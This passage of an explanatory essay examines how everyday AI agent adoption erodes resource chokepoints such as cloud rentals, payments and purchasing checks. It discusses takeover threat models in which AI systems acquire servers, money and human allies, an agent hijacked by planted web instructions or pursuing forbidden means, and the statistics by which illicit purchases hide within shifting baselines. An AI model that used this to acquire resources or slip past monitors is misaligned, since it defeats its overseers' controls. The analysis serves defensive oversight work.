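# Economic integration of AI and the widening of resource chokepoints

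## What is a resource chokepoint, and how might ordinary use of AI widen it?

A resource chokepoint is a point where someone can observe, limit or refuse access to a resource that many different plans would need. Banks that can hold payments control chokepoints, as do cloud companies that rent out computing power, laboratory suppliers that can turn down orders, and recruiters who can ask what a job is for. Governments have long used chokepoints against money laundering and weapons programmes. People who work on AI safety now propose using them against dangerous AI systems, both those that people misuse and those that pursue aims nobody gave them.

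Defenders can obstruct attacks they haven't foreseen by guarding resources that different attacks would need. This is useful because nobody can list every way a capable AI system might cause a catastrophe. For example, a plan to develop a weapon in secret and a plan to run thousands of unsanctioned copies of a model both need money, computing power, people who will do physical work, and in some cases controlled materials.

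AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as browsers, payment accounts or cloud services. Legitimate businesses want agents to buy, pay, hire and run infrastructure for them. Once agents do these things every day, a purchase by an AI system no longer looks unusual, and defenders who treated it as a warning sign need a different one.

### Why resources matter even without superintelligence

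Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human skills could be dangerous if there were enough of them. Older accounts of AI takeover imagined a system clever enough to invent its way past any obstacle, and guarding a bank account would do little to stop such a system. Karnofsky reasoned that training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system would already own enough to run a great many copies. Using a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that such a system arrives around 2036, he estimated that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and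 spend it on more hardware.

These numbers come from a forecast, so they are uncertain. The structure of the argument matters more here, because the AI systems in it win by having greater numbers and more resources than people, and they would have to acquire those resources. Karnofsky compares the situation to a huge, skilled population on another planet that can reach Earth only through the Internet. Attackers in that position would have to rent, buy and recruit. Karnofsky's answer to the objection that humans could switch the servers off is that the AI systems would need to acquire property and servers that nobody could shut down, and human allies to hold them. He thinks a relatively modest amount of such property could be enough. If he is right, the AI systems might not need to accumulate property on a scale that people would notice.

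In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects businesses to put AI systems everywhere in the economy by default because it is profitable. He thinks the alternative may be more dangerous in many ways, since a lone system in a world with few others would face little competition for server space. Keeping AI out of the economy to keep chokepoints narrow could therefore create risks of its own. Karnofsky also notes that widely used AI systems might already be operating drones and other military equipment. Chokepoints that limit what AI systems can acquire would not protect against their use of resources people have already put under their control.

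### Three senses of "narrow"

A chokepoint can be narrow because there are few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a government that wants to limit access to them has only one firm to deal with. A chokepoint can also be narrow because there are few legitimate users. If only a few laboratories have any reason to order a dangerous pathogen, its supplier can know each customer individually. Finally, a chokepoint can be narrow because dangerous use looks different from normal use, so a gatekeeper may spot it even among millions of customers.

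A resource can be a chokepoint in one of these senses but not in another. Money has many suppliers and almost everyone is a legitimate user, so a bank that monitors payments relies almost entirely on visible differences between legitimate and illegitimate use. Rented computing power has a few very large suppliers and many small ones, and its customers include most of the software industry. Suppliers of the most tightly controlled materials rely mostly on the short list of legitimate users and hardly need to study anyone's habits.

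Economic integration leaves the number of suppliers roughly unchanged, though rising demand may attract new ones. It mainly increases the number of legitimate users and weakens the visible difference. A small retailer that never had a reason to rent specialised chips may need them when it starts to run its own agents, which adds to the list of plausible customers. The visible difference weakens because a gatekeeper can see it only by comparing new activity with a baseline, her record or model of normal activity, and that baseline shifts when normal activity changes.

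An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Delegated authority is the permission that a principal gives an agent to spend, sign, hire or operate systems in its name. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) illustrates how broad that permission could become with an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To carry it out, an agent would have to transact with strangers. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an agent to writing a contract. No contract covers every case, so the agent has to fill the gaps. Because developers train these systems instead of programming their goals line by line, nobody can be sure what the agent is optimising when it does so. An agent can therefore make a purchase that is within its delegated authority but that the principal would have refused, and a seller who checks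 only that the agent has permission will not notice.

### The argument in steps

The case that integration weakens chokepoints can be set out as follows.

1. A plan that could do catastrophic harm needs resources that its author does not yet hold, and the author must obtain them from people or firms who could refuse.
2. Many of those people and firms cannot see what a buyer intends, so they judge a request by how far it departs from a baseline.
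3. Until recently, few legitimate customers let AI systems buy, pay, hire or run infrastructure on their own, so a request of that kind stood out.
4. Integration makes such requests common among legitimate customers.
5. A dangerous request from an AI system then departs less from the baseline, and gatekeepers must either let more dangerous requests through or stop more legitimate ones.
6. Chokepoints that depend on a visible difference therefore protect less than they did, unless defenders find a substitute for it.

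The third premise is somewhat too broad. Software has long traded shares, placed advertisements and rented extra servers at busy hours, and gatekeepers in those markets already include it in their baselines. But such software follows narrow rules, and an agent that decides for itself what to buy, from whom and why is a newer kind of customer. The first premise fails wherever people have already given the resources away, as with the drones.

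Most of the disagreement will be over the fifth premise, which assumes that gatekeepers were relying on the difference that integration erases. Sellers who check licences or customers' identities never relied on it, and sellers who gain better records from automated customers may find new differences to use. Estimating how much a given reduction in a difference weakens the defender requires the statistics of detection.

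### One company's servers

Take a company that sells crop forecasts to farmers. Its engineers used to rent extra servers from a cloud provider about five times a year, before planting and harvest. Now the company gives an AI agent a cloud account and a monthly budget, and tells it to keep the forecasts accurate and cheap.

The number of legitimate requests goes up. If the agent rents servers five times a day, the provider's log for this one customer grows from five entries a year to more than 1,800. The provider has other customers with agents, and it does not hire fraud analysts in proportion. A person once looked at every unusual rental, but now software has to check most of them.

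The requests also become more varied. The engineers always rented the same type of machine in the same region during office hours. The agent compares prices and tries whatever is cheapest that night, which may be a different chip on a different continent. It may also take sixty machines for an hour to test a new forecasting model. Hadfield and Koh's gap between a principal's wishes and an agent's choices adds to this variety, since the agent will make some rentals that no engineer at the company would have made. These rentals are all legitimate and become part of the baseline.

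The agent also gains access differently from the engineers, who filled in a web page and spoke to a salesperson for a large order. It uses a connection that the provider or a third party has built for machines. Many such connections follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents call outside tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 publicly listed tools of this kind, of which 8,469 were published by registered companies, including PayPal, Stripe and Google. Some of these connections may help the gatekeeper. A tool that does one thing, such as sending a payment, has clear risks, and its owner can log and limit each use. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser is a harder case, because the provider may be unable to tell it from a person.

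Finally, fewer people make decisions when a company seeks access to a resource. An engineer used to notice that servers were short, a manager approved the cost, and someone at the provider might call about a surprising order. Any of them could have asked a question, even though preventing a catastrophe wasn't their job. If an AI agent places the order and the provider's system approves it automatically, the rental can go through without anyone questioning it.

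Suppose that one night the account rents forty machines for a job that nobody at the company wants. Someone may have stolen the login, the agent may have followed an instruction planted on a web page, or it may be pursuing its own task by means that the company would forbid. Under the old pattern, this would have been the account's largest rental ever, made while every engineer was asleep, and the provider would have had good reason to hold it. Under the new pattern, the log already contains rentals of that size at that hour, so the provider has lost most of its evidence that something is wrong. The company still has some, because it knows, or could find out, that it has no such job to run. This suggests that some of the burden of detection will move from sellers to the principals whose agents buy from them.

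### A related argument that needs no hidden plan

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also worry about people dropping out of economic decisions, but for a different reason. They argue that economies, states and cultures produce outcomes people more or less want partly because people exert explicit control by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence, because these systems have always needed human labour and thought to function, and that need has kept them tied to human interests. They note that in the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Even the worst regimes in history relied on people, which left those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that could not meet basic needs.

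The manager who approves the server bill and the recruit who walks away from a job that seems wrong are both small examples of this implicit check. To that extent, the two arguments describe the same loss, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause it. They predict that firms will come under pressure to let AI systems decide on investment, hiring and suppliers, because the systems will eventually make those decisions better and faster. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then fall behind its rivals. This is a forecast based on incentives, and the adoption figures below show that it is too early to call it confirmed.

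The arguments differ on what has to go wrong. A chokepoint defender looks for one bad request among many good ones and assumes that a person or system is concealing a purpose. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every agent could stay within its delegated authority and every purchase could be lawful, while people's share of income and decisions shrank until they could no longer steer the system as a whole. Even a perfect detector of concealed purposes would not help, because there would be none to find. A society could also keep people firmly in charge of its economy and still miss the forty servers. A policy that keeps humans in purchasing and hiring decisions would help with both problems, but it would slow firms down, and they would notice immediately.

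### How far integration has gone by late 2026

Businesses now commonly use AI, but they seem to delegate authority to it much less often. The best official series for the United States comes from a survey that the Census Bureau sends to employer businesses every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share had reached 24.6% by the autumn and was 24.2% in the answers from 19 October to 1 November. The small dip means little, because an executive order had just obliged the bureau to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the share of firms answering that they did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Use is much more common among large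 firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated an average of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees over the six surveys to early October. He also warns against comparing any of these figures with those from before November 2025, when the bureau stopped asking only about "producing goods or services" and began to ask about any business function.

Surveys of executives give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. An October revision with close to 9,000 respondents in seven countries raised this to 78%, according to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Part of the gap from the Census figure is probably due to who answers, since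 the Census Bureau counts a three-person shop as one business and most American businesses are small. In the earlier version, the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

For chokepoints, it matters more which parts of a firm use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a special Census supplement, which had a response rate of around 10%. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT. Sourcing, which handles purchasing, was among the functions least likely to use it, along with production and distribution. Two thirds of the adopting firms said that AI only helped workers with tasks and neither replaced tasks nor created new ones. This suggests that people were still placing the orders in most American firms in early 2026.

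Small firms show a similar pattern. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026 and found that 86% were using AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations and about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), which covers the same research, adds that most relied on chatbots and only 18% used agentic AI. Graduates of a business programme are not typical owners, so the national figure may well be lower. Consistent with this, Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports from the December outlook of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that fewer than 10% of people use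 generative AI for work daily, and that integrated, high-intensity use in production remains relatively low but is rising rapidly.

None of these figures measures how many firms let an AI system spend, sign or hire. Stein's study of tools comes closest to a direct measure, because an agent's tools determine what it can do. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help an agent reason and those that act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Agents get these tools through small programs called servers. The number of published servers with some ability to make payments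 rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The payment count shows how quickly developers are building tools that let agents spend money, but not how much agents spend. Downloads show that a tool was installed, not that an agent used it, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Download records were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Software development accounts for about 90% of downloads, compared with 5% for business management, finance and customer service combined. The count of available tools is a lower bound because it excludes private tools. Stein also cites a survey of people who deploy agents, in which 68% typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a human had to intervene.

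Economy-wide averages may also understate the share of a particular gatekeeper's requests that come from agents. A few large customers with busy agents could raise that share for a cloud provider while most firms in the country still buy everything by hand. AI use is highest among large firms and those in information, finance and professional services, which are also heavy users of cloud computing and payment systems. The baseline is therefore likely to shift first in cloud computing and payments, well before national surveys show much delegated authority.

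## How does anomaly detection lose its baseline?

Gatekeepers who cannot see what a customer intends look for unusual requests. The cloud provider that rents servers to the crop-forecast company is a typical case. Its software measures features of each request, such as the number of machines, the hour, the region and how often the account has ordered that week. It uses past requests to build a model of normal activity, which may be as simple as an average and a typical spread for each feature. The further a new request is from that model, the higher its score. If the score passes the provider's chosen threshold, the software raises an alert, and a person decides whether to release the order, hold it or call the customer.

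The usual unit of distance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far normal values typically lie from their average. If legitimate requests follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about one in 740 will lie more than three standard deviations above the average.

Integration can already do damage at the first two steps. The credit-scoring company FICO argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that banks are losing signals they have used for decades to detect fraud. Hundreds of payments within seconds used to be a warning because no person could make them, but an authorised agent can. Banks can measure typing rhythm only when a person uses the device. FICO adds that banks trained their current models on data without agent customers, so they have no baseline yet for how an agent normally behaves. FICO sells fraud software and gains if banks believe this,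 though its point about speed is hard to dispute.

Gatekeepers could avoid baselines by looking for known patterns of abuse, which security engineers call signature detection. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* contrasts this with anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect and so can in principle catch attacks nobody has seen before. People who guard chokepoints because they cannot list every dangerous plan need anomaly detection.

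### How much an alert tells the reviewer

A detector's detection rate is the share of illicit requests that trigger an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that do. A provider can estimate both by testing the detector on requests it already knows to be illicit or legitimate. The person who reviews the alerts needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of alerts triggered by illicit requests. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all requests that are illicit.

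Bayes' rule connects these quantities. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Out of N requests, bN are illicit and trigger b × d × N alerts. The other (1 − b)N are legitimate and trigger (1 − b) × f × N alerts. Dividing the real alerts by all alerts removes N:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The ratio of real alerts to false ones is b/(1 − b) multiplied by d/f, where b is the share of requests that are illicit, d is the share of illicit requests flagged, and f is the share of legitimate requests flagged. An engineer can improve only d/f. If illicit requests are one in a million, even a detector with d/f of 1,000 will produce about a thousand false alerts for every real one.

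People tend to forget the first factor when they judge such cases by intuition. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick people.

He then applied the rule to a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and grouped the records into 100,000 events. With a detection rate of 70%, the false-alarm rate has to be as low as one in 100,000 for 58% of alerts to be real. At one in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alerts would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten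 times higher than he required. Those results date from 1993, and Axelsson acknowledged that his number of intrusions was a guess, though the formula does not depend on it.

### Example one: more purchases

Suppose a supplier receives 1,000 automated purchases a month, of which five are illicit. Its detector flags 80% of illicit purchases and 2% of legitimate ones. Each month it flags four illicit purchases and about 20 of the 995 legitimate ones. A reviewer therefore opens about 24 alerts, of which four are for illicit purchases.

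Then the supplier's customers adopt agents, and purchases rise to 100,000 a month while the illicit ones stay at five. The detector still catches four of the five, but it also flags 2% of the 99,995 legitimate purchases, or about 2,000. The reviewer now has about 2,004 alerts, of which about one in 501 is real, although the detector works as well as before.

The supplier could raise the threshold until false alarms fall back to 20. How many more illicit purchases it would then miss depends on how much their scores overlap with those of legitimate purchases. We can assume that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and measure all values in standard deviations above the average legitimate score.

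1. A false-alarm rate of 2% means that the old threshold stood at 2.05.
2. Since 80% of illicit purchases scored above 2.05, their average must lie 0.84 higher, at 2.89.
3. Twenty false alarms among 99,995 purchases is a rate of 0.02%, which requires a threshold of 3.54.
4. That is 0.65 above the average illicit purchase, and only 26% of illicit purchases score so high.

The reviewer gets a manageable list again, but the detector now catches 1.3 of the five illicit purchases on average instead of four.

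| Purchases | Illicit | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Real alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2% | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2% | 2,004 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.02% | about 21 | about 1.3 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 2% | 2,390 | 400 | 17% |

The 26% figure depends on the assumption of normal distributions, which matters most at thresholds this strict. Real customers include a few legitimate buyers with unusual habits and very high scores, who would make the result worse. The result would be much better if illicit purchases had some feature that legitimate ones almost never have.

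The example assumes that illicit purchases grow more slowly than legitimate ones. If they grow in proportion, from five to 500, precision does not fall, as the last row of the table shows. Axelsson doubted that intrusions would keep pace with the growth of data. He may be wrong about ordinary fraud, since criminals adopt agents too and more automated shops give them more to steal from. But a retailer's decision to automate its purchasing does not create more attempts to assemble the means for a catastrophe. If fraud keeps pace and these attempts do not, the supplier's precision will still look good while the request that matters most gets harder to find among the thefts.

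A defender can also raise the base rate by judging each agent instead of each purchase. Axelsson noted that his calculation treats each event separately, while someone who takes over an account may leave many traces in it. Suppose the 100,000 purchases come from 500 agents, and one agent made all five illicit ones. The base rate is then one in 20,000 for purchases but one in 500 for agents. Judging agents helps only if the illicit purchases come from the same agent and noticeably change its overall record.

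### Example two: more varied purchases

A detector can become less able to spot anomalies even when the number of requests stays the same. Suppose a company's weekly cloud spending has a standard deviation of $1,000. An unexplained extra $5,000 in one week is five standard deviations above the average. The company then hands the account to an agent that hunts for bargains and runs large experiments, and the standard deviation rises to $10,000. The same $5,000 is now only half a standard deviation above the average, which is within normal variation. The theft of an access key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is a real example, discussed below under computing power.

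If spending is normally distributed and the false-alarm rate is 2%, a detector that looks at the weekly total would catch the extra $5,000 in 99.8% of cases under the old pattern and 6% under the new one.

No choice of threshold will rescue it. A detector's rule amounts to a list of the observations that trigger an alert. The false-alarm probability is the chance that a legitimate week is on the list, and the detection probability is the chance that an illicit week is. The total variation distance between the two kinds of week is the largest gap between these chances that any list could produce. It is zero if the two kinds look identical and one if they never overlap. Detection can therefore exceed false alarms by at most that distance. Since the probability of a miss is one minus the probability of detection, it follows that

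false-alarm probability + miss probability ≥ 1 − total variation distance

For a shift of five standard deviations, the sum of the two errors can be as low as about 0.01. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the distance is about 0.20, so the sum is at least 0.80. Flagging weeks by tossing a coin would give a sum of 1.00.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use this inequality for the opposite purpose. They add random noise to statistics about a group so that publishing them doesn't reveal whether any one person is in it. They judge that a difference of half a standard deviation gives a person reasonable privacy, while a difference of three gives almost none, because an observer can then keep both errors at 7%. The paper also gives the exact trade-off for normal distributions, which produces the 26% in the first example. A busy agent's varied spending hides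 an illicit payment in roughly the same way that this noise hides a person in a survey.

Dong and colleagues also prove that processing the same data further cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. So a more advanced algorithm will not beat the limit of 0.80 for the company's account if its only input is the weekly total. To do better, the defender has to observe something else, such as who received the money or what job the servers ran.

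*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested a set of detectors on 20 kinds of fraud and loss in simulated payments by AI agents. In one kind, sellers charged between 15% and 70% more than they quoted, but 14.6% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote. The detectors flagged 3% of the overcharges, compared with 6.5% of honest sessions. Catching more overcharges would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds.

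Both researchers work for Gordon AI, the company that built the detectors, so they had little reason to make the detectors look bad. However, they modelled the simulation on 1,068 real settlements, most of them from a single agent, and had only about 30 test cases for each kind of fraud. A difference of less than 19 percentage points between two kinds may be due to chance.

### How a moving baseline absorbs adoption

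Gatekeepers rarely keep the same baseline for years. Customers' behavior changes with the seasons and the business cycle, so an old average would soon produce false alarms. A common solution is to re-estimate the baseline from the last few weeks.

Public health agencies have long experience of this, because they watch for outbreaks in data that are never quite stable. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use the Early Aberration Reporting System, a family of methods that needs very little history. *FluBreaks*, a study of early flu warnings from Google searches, explains that a short baseline keeps seasonal change from distorting the calculation. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas. The simplest takes the average and standard deviation of the last seven counts and raises an alarm if the new count is more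 than three standard deviations above that average.

A supplier could apply the same rule to its weekly orders from agents. Suppose these grow by ten a week, from 100 to 160 over seven weeks. Their average is 130 and their standard deviation is 21.6. If growth continues, the eighth week brings 170 orders and a score of 1.85, well below the alarm threshold of three. Any linear growth gives the same score, because a steeper rise increases the standard deviation and the gap from the average by the same proportion. Even compound growth sets off the alarm only at about 40% a week or more.

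The supplier wants this when the growth is legitimate, since otherwise it would get an alarm every week. But it also leaves more room for illicit orders. In the example, the eighth week could contain 24 extra orders without an alarm, or nearly 250 if orders had been growing by 100 a week. The faster businesses adopt agents, the larger an illicit increase has to be to trigger an alarm. Any illicit orders that pass then become part of the next baseline.

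A second version of the formula leaves out the two most recent weeks, so that the start of an outbreak does not immediately raise the average it is compared with. This version gives linear growth a score of 2.78, still below three. Leaving out recent weeks helps detect a sudden change but does little to help detect a long trend.

### Repairs, and when each one works

The most obvious repair is to compare activity with a fixed reference that someone has justified without looking at recent data, such as an approved budget, a contract or a list of the jobs an agent is supposed to run. This works where somebody knows what the activity should be and where that seldom changes. The crop-forecast company can say how many machines its spring forecast needs, but its cloud provider cannot. If the provider froze its baseline at the level before agents arrived, it would now flag many of its best customers.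 Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* points out that it is hard to specify a normal level for an unstable process, and that changes in how agencies collect data can look like changes in disease.

Srivastava and Paul warn that a seller can gradually shift a baseline built from its past dealings with a customer. They see the seller's published price as a promising fixed reference, because the seller would have to change it for every buyer. They consider such outside references the largest signal that detectors do not yet use, though they have not tested how much it would add.

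Cumulative totals help a defender detect a small excess that continues for a long time, but not a single payment. The defender adds up each week's difference from the expected level instead of judging each week separately. Suppose the extra $5,000 recurs every week and the weekly standard deviation is $10,000. After n weeks, the total excess is n × $5,000. If the weeks are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only to √n × $10,000, so the excess equals √n/2 standard deviations. It reaches three standard deviations after 36 weeks and five after 100. That may be soon enough to catch someone who is slowly siphoning off funds, but it is far too late to stop a plan that depends on getting the money this month.

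They also depend on knowing the expected level. If the company's legitimate needs have grown by $5,000 a week, the total will rise in the same way. For example, in data without random variation, the third version of the public health formula, which adds up scores over three weeks, raises an alarm at any steady growth, even growth too slow to matter. A supplier that used it during the adoption of agents would get alarms for as long as adoption continued.

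Separate baselines for comparable agents can remove that shared growth. The provider compares the crop-forecast agent with other forecasting agents in the same week. An agent stands out if it alone doubles its orders before planting, but not if they all do. This works if the agents do similar jobs, there are enough of them and few are compromised. If a standard deviation of $10,000 arises mostly because different companies have different habits, grouping similar agents restores a narrow baseline, but grouping does not help if each agent is itself erratic.

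A provider can go further and give each agent its own baseline. Srivastava and Paul set spending thresholds from each agent's past payments, which caught 90% of payments over the limit and 89% of cases of gradually rising payments. FICO makes a similar claim for one of its products, which learns each customer's own pattern and so does not need an agreed picture of normal agents. That claim needs an independent test. A new agent has no history from which to set a baseline, and a provider that refused every such agent would refuse every new customer. Many agents may also run on the same model, so an update could change them all in the same week, and comparing them with one another would then show nothing unusual.

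A baseline built from an agent's own past behaviour is weakest against an intruder who takes over the agent and keeps to its habits. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) simulated several attacks on agents that make payments. Compromised agents were among the harder cases to detect, with a detection rate of 72.27%. A compromised agent has valid credentials, so permission checks alone would pass it. The paper recommends combining those checks with a behaviour score. Real intruders may behave differently from the simulated ones.

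### Who reads the alerts?

Even a detector whose precision never falls can produce more alerts than anyone can read. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert in the first example, the original 24 take four hours a month and the 2,004 take 334 hours, which is two full-time jobs. If illicit purchases grow in proportion, one alert in six is still real, but the 2,390 alerts take almost 400 hours.

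If the supplier does not hire more reviewers, the existing ones will have to read only the sessions with the highest scores, which is the same as raising the threshold. The detection rate therefore depends on review capacity. When Srivastava and Paul allowed their detectors to flag 1% of honest traffic, the detectors caught 26% of the attacks. They caught 44% at 10% and 69% at 20%. Adding detectors also uses up review capacity. Seven detectors that each flagged 10% of sessions would together have sent 47% of sessions to review.

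People also stop taking alarms seriously when too many are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. A precision of one in six may already be too low for people to keep reading the alarms carefully.

Catalini, Hui and Wu give an economic reason to expect the shortage to get worse. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs to have a machine do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. The cost of execution falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification has a different formula:

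cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known / reviewer's experience

More computing power does not directly lower any of these terms. Unlike a programmer, who learns within moments whether her code runs, a reviewer who releases an odd order for laboratory equipment may never learn whether she was right. Her position is closer to that of an investor, who may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Slow or missing feedback also makes it hard for the reviewer's employer to measure the detection rate.

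In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine does it for less than a person's wage, and verifies the work only when that costs less than its verification budget. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect this zone to grow, and they fear that automation will remove the junior jobs that give people the experience to review well. This is theory, and the paper does not measure how fast either cost is changing in banks or cloud companies. But its comparison of automation and verification costs does fit the supplier, whose customers can multiply their orders at almost no cost while its reviewers still need ten minutes for each alert.

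Very small payments are an extreme case. The median payment in the data Srivastava and Paul used was $0.007, so a $1 human review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. Even at ten cents a review, running the detectors would have cost more than the payments they protected. Srivastava and Paul conclude that people should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review single payments. This restriction applies only to tiny payments. If a review costs $1, the detectors cost about as much as the payments they protect when the median payment is around $0.05, and the cost of review no longer dominates above $0.50.

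Their calculation compares the money a review saves the firm with what the review costs. This is the wrong comparison for a catastrophic plan, because a $40 order could contribute to vastly more than $40 of harm, most of it to people other than the seller. A seller that considers only its own losses will buy too little review. Catalini and colleagues therefore want firms to be liable for the damage that unverified systems cause, so that firms spend more on verification. They also recommend simulated practice for reviewers and better records of what agents do, which would shorten the wait for evidence. They warn against using AI systems to check other AI systems, since both may miss the same problems. But AI reviewers could also relieve the shortage, and they are part of the later argument that integration helps defenders.

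The model also implies an upper limit on automation. If a society or firm will accept only a certain amount of unverified and possibly harmful work, the number of agents it can safely deploy depends on the share of their work that people can verify. A supplier could accept only as many automated orders as its reviewers can cover at a tolerable detection rate. In the first example, to keep catching 80% of illicit purchases with four hours of review a month, the supplier would have to accept about 1,000 orders and turn away the other 99,000.

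## Can financial and purchasing checks still single out a dangerous transaction?

Suppose the crop-forecast company's agent wants to pay a new supplier $4,000. The payment is subject to several checks, most of them older than AI agents. The company's bank verified who owned the business when it opened the account. The company's purchasing rules may stop the order before it reaches the bank. If the agent pays, the bank's software scores the payment for fraud in a fraction of a second, and other software later searches the account's history for signs of money laundering.

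| Check | What it mostly relies on | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Know your customer (KYC) | Identity | Customers who are not who they claim to be |
| Fraud scoring | The payer's behaviour, plus some fixed rules | People spending money that belongs to someone else |
| Anti-money-laundering monitoring | Fixed rules, lists of names and the account's behaviour | Money that comes from crime or goes to people under sanctions |
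| Company purchasing controls | Fixed rules and the judgement of several employees | Theft, mistakes and waste |

None of these checks directly tests for a dangerous purpose. A buyer who pays with his own money from his own account and receives the goods he ordered may pass all of them, whatever he plans to do with the goods. Banks look for payments to terrorists and weapons programmes, but they depend heavily on lists of people already under suspicion. Financial checks are therefore most likely to stop a dangerous plan when the planner has to steal money, invent a customer or break a company's rules. A person with honest savings who misuses an AI system would not have to do any of these things, but an AI system acting without anyone's permission usually would, because it has no legal identity or money of its own.

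### Opening an account

Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a bank confirms that a customer exists, finds out who owns and controls a business, and compares names with sanctions lists. It usually also asks what the account is for. These checks rely on identity, so having more AI agents does not weaken them the way it weakens anomaly detection.

However, the bank learns about the principal, while the agent makes the choices. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that KYC and multi-factor authentication assume a human user who explicitly approves each payment. With an agent, the bank would also have to verify which agent is acting and what its principal wanted. The bank may know that the crop-forecast company is real without knowing whether the company wants to pay this supplier. FICO adds that agents may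 pass a task along a chain of other agents, and that investigators have not yet learned to trace such chains back to a person. Developers hope to close this gap with verified identities for agents and with mandates, verifiable records of what a principal has authorised an agent to do.

People who open accounts also meet obstacles that have little to do with their identity. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows a fictional entrepreneur, Sam, who wants to sell a sales dashboard online. He registers a web address, enters his card details, types in a code sent to his phone, and then creates more accounts with a cloud provider and a website builder. Even to connect his software directly to a service, he first has to fill in a web form himself. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino work for a company called Fewsats and want agents to take part in markets, so they regard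 these steps as a barrier to remove. They write that account creation and payment "actively resist automation", for example through CAPTCHA puzzles, but they accept that websites needed such measures against malicious software.

These obstacles have acted as a crude chokepoint. A website that demands a phone code hinders every agent, including unauthorised ones, without its owner having to judge what any of them is trying to do. Once businesses build ways for agents to use their sites, they have to decide which agents to allow.

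People already seem to be using AI agents to open bank accounts. Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls* reports that BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, found that nearly half of the agent interactions it detected in its customers' sessions took place during account opening. BioCatch published this figure while launching a product that detects agents, and the figure comes without a total or a count of fraudulent interactions. Many may have been people asking an assistant to fill in a tedious form. Still, a new customer has no history to compare against, so the bank has to rely on the identity check.

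That check was imperfect before agents arrived. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Evolving Threats Beneath The Surface* (2026) reports that synthetic identities made up 11% of all reported fraud in 2025. Fraudsters assemble these identities from details stolen from several real people. Crowdfund Insider's *Global Fraud Rates Surge 8%* (2026) explains that such fraud has no immediate victim to report it.

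### Scoring a payment that no person makes

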